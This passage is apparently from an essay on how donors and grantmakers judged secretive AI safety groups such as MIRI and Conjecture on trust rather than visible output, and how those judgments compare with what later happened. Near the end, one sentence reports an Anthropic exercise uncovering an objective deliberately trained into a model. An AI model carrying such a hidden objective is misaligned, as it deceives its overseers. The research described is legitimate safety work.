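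A committee took over the fund from Beckstead. In EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), one of the new managers, Oliver Habryka, explained why he had recommended $50,000 for MIRI. He thought the organization was making real progress, though he was unsure how fast. He cited logical induction as surprising evidence that its methods could work. He also admired the staff, including early employees of several start-ups and Edward Kmett, a core developer of the Haskell language. But much of his case did not depend on the research or on technical skill.

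Habryka pointed out that MIRI's core staff had worked on alignment when doing so brought little money or status. He took this as a strong sign of integrity and expected them to make good decisions even when their incentives favored other choices. He thought MIRI would often be right even when it did something strange and he could not see why it was a good idea. He saw this as a reason to fund MIRI even when he had no opinion of his own about a project.

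Habryka's argument could excuse almost any secrecy policy, since withholding research is a strange decision whose benefits outsiders can't see. Working for years on an unpopular problem is good evidence that somebody is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. The argument also applied less well to the people MIRI was hiring by then, because by his own account alignment research had recently begun to offer funding, status and a stable social life.

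Habryka also cited MIRI's other supporters as a reason for the grant. They included Open Philanthropy, BERI, Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety) and smaller donors he trusted. He kept the grant small because MIRI already had solid funding. He said he would think very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars to give away each year, and that he was confused about how much good extra money would do at MIRI.

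A year later another manager, Helen Toner, recommended $100,000 for MIRI. In EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020) she acknowledged that MIRI was hard to evaluate, both because of its secrecy and because the importance of its public work depended on guesses about how AI would develop. She still thought there was enough evidence of good work, and cited the team's record, some recent hires, and a MIRI decision theory paper accepted by *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field.

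That paper is the best evidence of the three for an outsider, because the journal's referees had no obvious reason to favor MIRI. It also helps answer the complaint that academic philosophers had ignored MIRI's decision theory. But its acceptance is evidence about only one published paper, in a field where MIRI had always been fairly open, and a group can write good philosophy while its secret engineering projects fail.

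In the same round, the fund gave $68,200 to Rethink Priorities for research on nuclear weapons and AI arms control, partly because the group published its results often. Matt Wage, the fund manager who recommended the grant, expected it to be fairly clear whether the research was good, which would help the group improve and help donors know when to stop funding it. The fund could not expect the same of MIRI. Most of MIRI's work was hidden, so a donor who trusted the wrong people might keep giving for years without finding out.

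### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies on a rotating group of recommenders. The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process" (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do. The funder can then simulate what would happen if different recommenders controlled different shares of the money.

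A recommender from an earlier round, which distributed $9.6 million, has described the mechanics. Recommenders entered the value of the first dollar, the total amount the applicant could usefully spend, and the shape of the curve between them. If the first dollar is worth $v$ and money stops being useful at $L$ dollars, the default straight line values an extra dollar, after the first $x$ dollars, at

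$$u(x) = v\left(1 - \frac{x}{L}\right).$$

At half of $L$, an extra dollar is worth half as much as the first. The software then let each recommender in turn assign $1,000 to whichever applicant they valued most at the margin, until the money ran out.

Under this system an applicant doesn't need broad support. If only one member of Open Philanthropy's five-person committee in the example had wanted to fund a group, averaging would have reduced the grant to a fifth of what that member proposed. In the S-process, one recommender could supply nearly the whole sum from their own share. This is good for unusual research that most judges don't understand, but it also means a secretive group needs only one person's trust.

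The same recommender thought applicants in that round mostly had to pass a threshold. There was more money than well-known places to spend it, so once somebody trusted a group, its stated ability to use more money could matter more than how good it was compared with the others. The recommender said the usual questions included whether the group had a track record and whether the recommenders knew its people. The recommenders spent many hours on the work, but this one thought that was far too little time for the amount at stake.

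Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, lists grants that Tallinn made to MIRI through the fund in the first half of 2020 and the first half of 2021, without giving reasons for them. A later donor could see that MIRI had passed the process twice, but not whether its research, staff, or other backers had impressed a recommender.

### The regrantors who saw Conjecture's plans

Conjecture tried to win funders' trust by telling some of them more than it told the public. In August 2022 it shared documents and discussed its strategy in a private Slack channel with about 15 regrantors and the staff of the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Conjecture later called these conversations a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organization had gone through, and said it would be happy to publish them if the other participants agreed.

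The regrantors could question Conjecture's leaders and compare answers, which readers of its public posts could not do. But their role differed from that of a financial auditor, who has the right to inspect a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on them. Conjecture decided what to put in the channel, and its description of the discussions mentioned its plans and strategy but not the contents of its secret projects. The participants published no joint opinion. Small donors and job candidates learned of the discussions only when Conjecture complained that Omega, its anonymous critics, had used them.

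According to Omega, Conjecture wanted a second large investment round from people sympathetic to effective altruism so that it could concentrate on alignment research. It raised little from them and returned to venture capital. The prominent effective altruist funders who did give money gave much less than Conjecture had asked for.

This looks bad for Conjecture, because people who knew more than the public mostly chose not to invest. But the account comes from its critics, and the funders didn't publish their reasons. They may have disliked the research, the leadership, the growth plans or the price. FTX's collapse in November 2022, three months after the discussions, also ended the Future Fund, so Conjecture would have lost some of the money it had hoped for regardless of what funders thought of it.

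Conjecture believed that the channel had damaged its reputation. It thought that being open with the regrantors had shaped much of what the leading AI safety people in the San Francisco Bay Area thought of it, including the belief that it was not open. If this is true, other secretive groups have a reason to tell funders less. They might be more willing to talk if both sides agreed in advance to publish a short statement of who had seen what and whether those people would fund the group.

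The investors who did back Conjecture offered a different kind of endorsement. Omega assumed that they mainly wanted a profit, and pointed out that one of them, Nat Friedman, had expressed scepticism about AI safety and strongly supported open-source software, which fits badly with a policy of secrecy. Hobbhahn replied that the investors he knew of seemed fairly committed to safety by venture capital standards. Shah thought it reasonable to assume a profit motive unless there was evidence against it. Even an investor who is excellent at judging founders may be judging whether they will build a valuable company, which they might do without making AI any safer.

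### Conflicts of interest

Trust-based grantmaking favors people the funder knows well, who are often friends, colleagues or housemates. Larks found the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's 2016 write-up "painful to read". He wrote that one would normally hope analysts did not live with the people they were assessing, or date their coworkers. He added that this was consistent with Open Philanthropy's stated approach, which gave low priority to avoiding conflicts of interest and to making its decisions understandable to outsiders.

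The usual reply is that the field was tiny, and many of the few people qualified to assess MIRI's research had worked or socialized with its staff. A rule against all such connections would have excluded Christiano, probably the best-informed reviewer Open Philanthropy had. This is a good reason to consult people with connections, but a much weaker reason to let them decide on the grant. In 2016 Open Philanthropy at least used outside reviewers as well.

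The Long-Term Future Fund had similar problems and disclosed some of them in its write-ups. In EA Funds' *April 2019*, Habryka recommended $20,000 for an independent researcher who lived in his group house. He listed this among his reasons for hesitating, along with the lack of independently verifiable evidence of the researcher's competence. He recommended the grant partly because one of the researcher's collaborators strongly supported it. The fund also gave $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which was technically Habryka's employer because it provided operational support to LessWrong, where he worked.

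In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a fund manager described the policy. If a manager with a possible conflict cast a vote that affected the outcome, the fund described the conflict in its write-up and sometimes added an assessment by a manager with fewer ties. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the fund, was also drafting stricter rules for managers who recommended grants to their own organizations.

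When a recommender discloses a conflict of interest, readers know to discount the recommendation, but not by how much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund went further in the $9.6 million round. Recommenders with a conflict could answer questions about an applicant, but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund it. This rule stopped recommenders from funding their friends directly, but they could still build up the reputation of a friend's project beforehand, and the other recommenders were free to fund it.

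A conflict of interest can also make an endorsement less informative even when nobody has behaved badly. In 2016 Larks discussed a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute who had publicly explained his decision to donate to MIRI. Donating to his own employer would have been inappropriate, so Larks concluded that the fellow's choice was almost no evidence of which organization was the better place to give.

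### Closed networks

A funder who relies on trusted contacts tends to find people those contacts already know. Habryka defended this in 2019 when he recommended $30,000 for a researcher who had recently left another AI organization. He argued that finding a new place for someone who had already shown skill and earned trust was easier than finding someone completely new. A similarly able outsider might need several years to learn the community's ideas and earn its trust.

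He was right about the costs of searching, but under this policy the funder learns more about insiders than outsiders. Insiders receive grants, which give them chances to build a record that justifies the next grant. Outsiders of the same ability have less to show. A funder that looked only at the results of its past grants would not see what the people it overlooked could have done.

The Long-Term Future Fund supported MIRI largely on trust, and it also used MIRI's judgment to decide whom else to trust. In the same round as MIRI's $50,000 grant, the fund gave $30,000 each to three independent researchers recommended by Alex Zhu, another of its managers. Zhu found their ideas promising and said he learned a lot from talking to them. MIRI researchers were to assess the quality of all three people's work. One of the three had co-founded a company with Zhu, and a MIRI researcher had recommended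 another.

MIRI's researchers may well have been the best available judges, since all three projects were close to MIRI's own style of research. But if MIRI was pursuing the wrong questions, its researchers would probably not have noticed the same mistake in work they liked. A reviewer from another research tradition might have disliked all three projects for bad reasons, as MIRI's defenders feared in 2016, but would still have been more likely to catch an error that MIRI's circle shared.

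Insiders also have some advantages as judges. They can watch how somebody handles mistakes and disagreements over several years, which is better evidence of character than a polished application. They also expect to meet the same people again, so they have a reason to recommend carefully. These advantages help more in judging whether someone is honest and hardworking than in judging whether the research will succeed. On the second question, everyone in the network may have learned the same views from the same people.

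### When endorsements copy one another

Several funders can support the same group without there being several independent reasons to do so. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a donor thinks it 20% likely that a secretive group is doing good research, which is odds of 1 to 4. Three respected funders then endorse it, and the donor considers each endorsement strong enough to triple the odds. If the funders reached their views independently, the probability rises to

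$$\frac{0.25 \times 3^3}{1 + 0.25 \times 3^3} = \frac{6.75}{7.75} \approx 87\%.$$

Now suppose that only one funder investigated the group and the other two followed it. The donor has one real piece of evidence, and the probability is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 3}{1 + 0.25 \times 3} = \frac{0.75}{1.75} \approx 43\%.$$

The same would be true if all three had relied on one adviser whose name the donor never heard. Most real cases fall between these figures. If the two later funders did a little checking of their own, enough for each to multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, the probability would be about 63%.

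Some of MIRI's endorsements overlapped. Beckstead's judgment influenced decisions at two funders. Habryka cited Open Philanthropy's support as one of his reasons for endorsing MIRI in 2019, and he later served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In April 2020 MIRI announced its grants from Open Philanthropy, BERI and the Long-Term Future Fund together. Counting these as three separate endorsements would have been a mistake if one funder had treated another's support as evidence. Toner's reasons suggest that the 2020 grant was not based only on other funders' support, because she cited a journal acceptance that did not depend on their opinions.

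Relying on another funder's judgment can be reasonable, because a small fund would waste time repeating an investigation that a larger one had done well. In 2019 Habryka recommended $27,000 for a forecasting project without assessing it in detail, because BERI and the Future of Humanity Institute had already investigated it and the applicant needed the money only because of administrative problems with other funders. This was sensible, and he told readers what he had done. But the next funder would be wrong to count his grant as a third investigation.

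Funders can also copy each other's refusals, and this may have happened with Conjecture. Suppose an observer starts at 50% and thinks that an informed funder's refusal should cut the odds to a third. One refusal lowers the estimate to 25%, and three independent refusals lower it to about 4%. But the regrantors had read the same documents and joined the same discussions. If one or two respected people spoke against the company early on, many of the later refusals may have added little evidence.

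A donor can reduce this problem by asking each funder what it examined itself and whether it would have given the money if nobody else had. Habryka answered both questions for a $30,000 grant to a doctoral student who was trying to measure and limit an AI system's side effects. He had read some of the research and thought it very unlikely to lead to much progress on the central problems of alignment, but he admired the way the student worked. He recommended the grant because other researchers he trusted were excited about the project, and said that without their enthusiasm he probably would have recommended a smaller grant or none. A donor who read this would know to ask those researchers for their reasons.

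## What later outcomes showed about the earlier judgments

By 2026 several of the funders, critics and employees described so far could compare what they had said with what happened. Hindsight is attractive evidence because people can use it without seeing secret documents or being trained in logic, but it is easy to misuse.

A project that failed may still have been a good bet, and one failure is only weak evidence about whether a sceptic or an enthusiast has better judgment. Suppose one judge gives a project a 10% chance of success, another gives it 40%, and the project fails. The first judge gave failure a 90% probability and the second gave it 60%, so the failure favours the first by only 1.5 to 1. An observer who trusted both equally beforehand should now put 60% on the first judge being the better guide.

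Research can also stay undisclosed after it ends, so outsiders may learn that a group gave up but not how close it came to succeeding. Most information about how a project turned out comes from the organization that ran it. An admission of failure is more credible than a claim of success because a group seldom gains by making one, but the group still chooses its timing and wording.

### The research MIRI gave up on

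In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares acknowledged that the undisclosed research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI had begun this research in 2017 to find practical foundations other than gradient descent for an AI system that people could align.

Soares didn't know why MIRI's project had failed. He thought MIRI might have carried out the plan badly, the subject might be too hard, or the theory behind the project might be flawed. The difference would matter a great deal to a funder, because bad execution counts against the team and a flawed theory counts against the ideas, while a hard subject is a risk the funder knowingly took. Outsiders who had never seen the research couldn't tell which explanation was right.

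MIRI stopped this project partly because its leaders believed the field had to finish its work before AGI arrived, and they thought the project was moving too slowly for that. It could therefore fail even if its theory was sound. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying ideas, and a few staff stayed on to try to rescue them. Others moved to different experiments, and some left the institute.

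The admission also lets readers check MIRI's earlier reports on its own progress. MIRI's report for 2018 was upbeat. In December 2019 it still described progress as steady but said it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later its leaders had lost hope. A donor who relied on the phrase "steady progress" would have had little warning. The useful part of the 2019 report was the disappointment, to which Larks had given little weight.

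According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI's annual spending between 2019 and 2024 peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, the last year of the programme, when the team was at its largest. Spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022.

### What MIRI released

In its public strategy posts, MIRI only outlined the 2017 programme. Its December 2020 statement repeated three themes from 2018: new foundations for optimization, forms of reasoning that people can inspect, and experiments on specific alignment problems. Neither that statement nor the January 2024 strategy update contained a theorem, program or experimental result from the work.

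The failure of the research weakened the case for keeping it secret. A method that doesn't work is less likely to help somebody build dangerous AI, and a clear account of what went wrong could have saved other researchers from trying it. MIRI may have thought that parts of the theory were still dangerous, or that a write-up was a poor use of time, but it gave neither reason in the statement.

MIRI published other research from the same years but warned that this public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. It was most interested in two pieces of the public work. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without first assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, covers reasoners with no hypothesis that matches the world they are in. Both respond to criticisms MIRI had long made of AIXI and similar theories.

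Two older results also reached journals. Open Philanthropy's reviewers were very divided over Kosoy's unfinished draft in 2016, and in 2020 the *Journal of Applied Logics* published a later version, written with Appel. MIRI's *December 2020 newsletter* (2020) announced that Critch's paper on cooperation between programs, which Soares had named as a possible substitute for weaker ones, had appeared the year before. The publication of Critch's paper supports Soares's claim that the 2016 batch was not MIRI's best work by academic standards, but it has no bearing on the advisors' main doubt, whether such work would make AI safer.

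Some of what outsiders took for secrecy was ordinary delay. In 2022 MIRI released a strategy document that Yudkowsky had drafted in 2017. Staff had wanted to publish it for years but had never produced a revision they liked, so they posted the draft almost unedited.

### From alignment research to public warnings

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan. It kept its Agent Foundations team at the same size, supported the 2017 research on a smaller scale, and wrote up its general views on AI risk. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Politicians and the public had also responded to its warnings better than it expected.

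Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with this choice in a footnote to the organization's own strategy announcement. She thought MIRI had a greater advantage in research over the medium to long term. She wanted more empirical researchers, and theory that drew on Agent Foundations to support safety standards. Without the footnote, outsiders might have assumed that everyone who had seen the undisclosed work supported the change.

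In the same announcement, MIRI said it was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. Within six months the Agent Foundations team was gone. MIRI wrote in its newsletter that Garrabrant and his colleagues would be "parting ways" with it at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding, and the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. The two accounts are compatible, but a donor who read only the newsletter could easily have thought the researchers left by choice.

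By the end of 2025 MIRI supported only a small amount of in-house alignment research. Soares and Yudkowsky had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the institute was campaigning for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, including about $2.3 million for "Research". That category now mostly covered governance work, so the figure isn't comparable to MIRI's old research budget.

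MIRI's *Announcing* (June 2026) introduced a daily news and commentary service called AI StopWatch. MIRI also reported that its governance team had six papers at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. MIRI had once complained that AI had no suitable venue for the kind of results MIRI produced. Its current research is much easier for outsiders to assess, because they can read the papers and anyone who knows the subject can dispute the claims. That autumn MIRI was still writing mainly about policy, including calls from AI executives and employees for a possible slowdown.

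MIRI's finances had recovered too. Its 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money, against a target of $6 million. About 195 of its roughly 350 donors were new. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and that MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. Moskovitz's fortune had also paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, but his gift doesn't show that the earlier trust in MIRI was justified. MIRI had asked donors to support a public campaign, and somebody could give generously to that while thinking the secret research had been a waste of money.

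### Were the doubters right about MIRI?

In the 2016 review, Open Philanthropy's advisors doubted Agent Foundations. The programme that failed was a different, more engineering-heavy one that started in 2017, so its failure does not directly test the review.

The advisors' clearest prediction was that Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, that is, by 2036. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI, or 2032, and MIRI cited the strength of recent language models as a reason for its change of strategy. Most of its researchers had therefore come to expect something close to the scenario in which the advisors thought its research was least likely to help. MIRI closed the Agent Foundations team the following summer.

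This is a considerable point in the advisors' favour, but MIRI had not adopted their view of what to do instead. It was at least as pessimistic about other people's alignment research, including the kind of approach Christiano and Dewey preferred. The advisors had claimed that other research would reduce risk more than MIRI's, and nobody will be able to settle that until somebody finds out how to align very capable systems or fails to.

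Dewey's 10% estimate is even harder to score, because it applied only if the research matured, and the research never did. His request for an example of the theory helping with a real AI system was easier to check. Demski was still developing ideas from logical induction in 2020, and thought one of his write-ups described an important shift in perspective. MIRI's researchers still found the result interesting, but that isn't the kind of example Dewey wanted.

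The larger grants are closer to a bet on the research that failed. From October 2017 to 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI about $14.1 million, and for most of that time the undisclosed research was MIRI's biggest project. The last and largest award came about eight months before Soares's statement. How badly this reflects on the committee's judgment depends on the odds it gave the research, which Open Philanthropy never published and the grant sizes don't reveal. The failure should hardly have surprised members who saw a 5% chance of a large success, but members who saw an even chance were overconfident.

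The grants were also for general support, and much of the case for them rested on MIRI's people, so it matters how those people acted when their plan failed. MIRI stopped, said so publicly and did not ask small donors for money until it had a new plan. These are good signs about its integrity, and they fit Habryka's expectation in 2019 that its staff would make good decisions when their incentives pointed elsewhere. Acting this way was also easier for MIRI than it would have been for a poorer group. MIRI (2024) explained that major support in 2020 and 2021, together with its reduced research ambitions, had let it go without a formal fundraiser since 2019. Money from funders who trusted MIRI as researchers therefore helped it become a campaigning organization, which not all of them may have wanted.

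Larks's 2018 judgment turned out well, partly by luck. A small donor who followed it avoided paying for two years of unsuccessful secret work, but Larks would also have refused if the research had been about to succeed. Taylor's opinion that the private research was worse than MIRI's earlier public work also fits what happened, but she published it in 2021, after MIRI had announced the failure, so it doesn't count as a prediction.

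### Conjecture after its first months

Conjecture assessed itself much earlier in its life, in a November 2022 retrospective (Conjecture, 2022). The retrospective covered eight months in which three founders and five early employees had hired a team, built infrastructure, tried several research agendas and raised money. Ben Pace, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), liked how open they were about the difference between shipping things they were pleased with and making progress on alignment. The company had also run an incubator, Refine, to produce independent researchers with new agendas of their own. It does not seem to have succeeded, judging by what Adam Shimi, who ran it, wrote afterwards.

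Beren Millidge, then the head of research, described his own year similarly in *Intellectual progress in 2022* (2023). He had learned a good deal about how start-ups and investment work but had published less. So people at the company were saying by early 2023 that it had little visible output, several months before Omega did.

The later history is much harder to follow. Conjecture's *Latest Articles* lists a two-year review from February 2024 and a December 2022 conversation about alignment between Christiano and Conjecture's co-founder Gabriel Alfour, which appeared 14 months after it took place. At the end of 2024 the company published a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software. This was another plan, and outsiders already had too few results to compare with the first one. Whether cognitive emulation succeeded, and the state of the company in 2026, are not established.

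Omega had made one forecast that someone with access could check. It thought Conjecture would probably stop making progress on its products and turn to scaling up language models, which would add to the race between AI companies. This is more useful criticism than a general warning about commercial pressure because it describes a specific event. It is also not established whether that event happened.

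### One post that Omega passed over

The clearest outcome concerns research that Omega mentioned but did not discuss. In December 2022, three weeks after the retrospective, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Millidge posted an interim report on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal text and the names of fruit. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by storing each feature as a pattern spread over many neurons. These patterns overlap, so researchers have to separate them to understand what the network is doing.

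An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input is a list of neuron activations, $x$. The autoencoder turns it into a longer list of numbers, $h$, and uses $h$ to build a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|.$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes using many entries of $h$ at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The loss is lowest when the autoencoder can reconstruct each input well from a few entries, and the hope is that each entry then corresponds to one real feature.

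Nobody has a list of the true features in a real network, so it is hard to tell whether the method has found them. Sharkey and his colleagues therefore generated artificial activations from features they chose. They trained a very simple sparse autoencoder on these activations and found that it recovered the original features. They also had some incomplete observations from a small language model, and wrote that they were posting quickly so that others could start using the method.

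Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs posted replications in June 2023, the same month as Omega's critique. That September, they published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* with Sharkey and two colleagues, and a leading machine learning conference accepted it. In October, Anthropic researchers reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they had broken the activity of 512 neurons in a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features. By the summer of 2024, Anthropic had extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models, OpenAI had trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind had publicly released over 400 autoencoders.

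Conjecture's post deserves only part of the credit. Neuroscientists had used sparse coding since the 1990s, other researchers had already applied it to language models, and Anthropic had suggested it for dealing with superposition in September 2022. Anthropic would very likely have arrived at the method without Conjecture. The post's own contribution was to show that a simple version that took little compute worked where the right answer was known, and to draw in a few independent researchers. Hobbhahn was right to point out in 2023 that the post had drawn them in, though he was not a neutral judge, since Sharkey had by then joined him at Apollo.

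Doubts about sparse autoencoders grew in 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on 113 datasets, using them to detect properties of a text from a model's activations under difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over simpler methods. In *AxBench*, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model was a better way to steer it than using autoencoders. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that autoencoders did worse than a standard technique at spotting harmful requests, and made research on them a lower priority. Rohin Shah, who had challenged Hobbhahn's defence of Conjecture, co-wrote the report.

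Those tests mostly concern tasks where the researcher already knows what to look for. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for finding things nobody expected. In an exercise Anthropic published that same month, investigators used them, among other tools, to uncover an objective that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. The method was widely adopted, but its value is still disputed.

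An evaluator's verdict on the post would have depended heavily on when they judged it. In June 2023 it looked like another preliminary report. A year later it looked like an early step toward one of the most active areas of interpretability research. By the spring of 2025, some of the people who knew the method best were moving away from it. Anyone who scores an early judgment by the post's later influence is choosing one of these dates, often without saying so.

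Omega judged that all of Conjecture's research combined fell below the standard of a workshop paper. This could fairly describe the average post and still be a poor guide to the research's value, because in hits-based research one item can matter more than all the rest. The three pieces Omega focused on all predated the sparse autoencoder post. Conjecture's leaders did not build the company around sparse autoencoders, and Sharkey left. An investor who backed Conjecture got little from the method, and a funder who followed the researchers to their next jobs would have done better.

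The post was also unusually easy to check. It made a small claim about artificial data with known answers, so a funder in early 2023 could have paid a graduate student to repeat the experiment in a few weeks. That would have shown that the method worked on toy data, but not that it would prove important. Nobody could have run a similar test on the simulators post, which made no claim that definite, or on cognitive emulation, because Conjecture withheld the details. When early work makes a claim that can be tested this easily, a judge will learn more by testing it than by asking whether the write-up looks like a conference paper.

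This post gets attention only because it spread, and most preliminary reports don't, so it isn't a reason for evaluators to be generous to every rough post. But it could spread only because it was public. If Conjecture had kept it secret, outsiders would have counted it as another miss.

### Earlier judgments and later outcomes

In the table, "not known" means public sources are not enough to determine the outcome, and "none published" means the judgment came without a forecast.

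| Judgment | Evidence used | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's advisors on Agent Foundations, 2016 | Papers, talks with MIRI, knowledge of the agenda | Unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years | MIRI closed the team in 2024; the period runs to 2036 |
| Dewey, 2017 | About 100 hours of study and the advisors' views | About a 10% chance of being very helpful if the research matured | It did not mature, so the estimate remains untested |
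| Open Philanthropy's grant, 2017 | One expert's very positive review, plus earlier reasons | A nontrivial chance of extremely valuable research | Logical induction led to further theory; any large effect on safety: not known |
| MIRI on its hidden research, 2018 | Its own view from inside | Continued progress, in line with high expectations | "Largely failed", by its own account in 2020 |
| Larks, 2018 | Public output, budget and reserves | None published on the quality of the hidden work | The hidden programme failed, but his refusal did not depend on this |
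| Open Philanthropy's committee, 2019 and 2020 | Submitted materials and members' votes | None published | The main hidden programme failed within a year of the second grant |
| Habryka, 2019 | Logical induction, the staff's record, other funders | Real progress, and good decisions under pressure | The main research failed; MIRI stopped it and said so |
| Taylor, 2021 | Her time at MIRI until 2017 | None published; she judged the private research worse than the earlier public work | Not known, because the research is still private |
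| Regrantors who declined to fund Conjecture, 2022 | Private documents and discussion | None published | Not known |
| Omega on Conjecture's research, 2023 | Public posts and private conversations | Little of value from this team without changes | One post anticipated a widely used method whose usefulness researchers dispute |
| Omega on cognitive emulation, 2023 | A public outline without details | Unlikely to work | Not known |
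| Omega on Conjecture's business, 2023 | Its funding, products and past conduct | A probable turn to scaling up language models | Not known |
| Hobbhahn on Conjecture, 2023 | Its short projects and how it changed its methods | A hit was still possible | Others took up sparse autoencoders, but the lead author had left |
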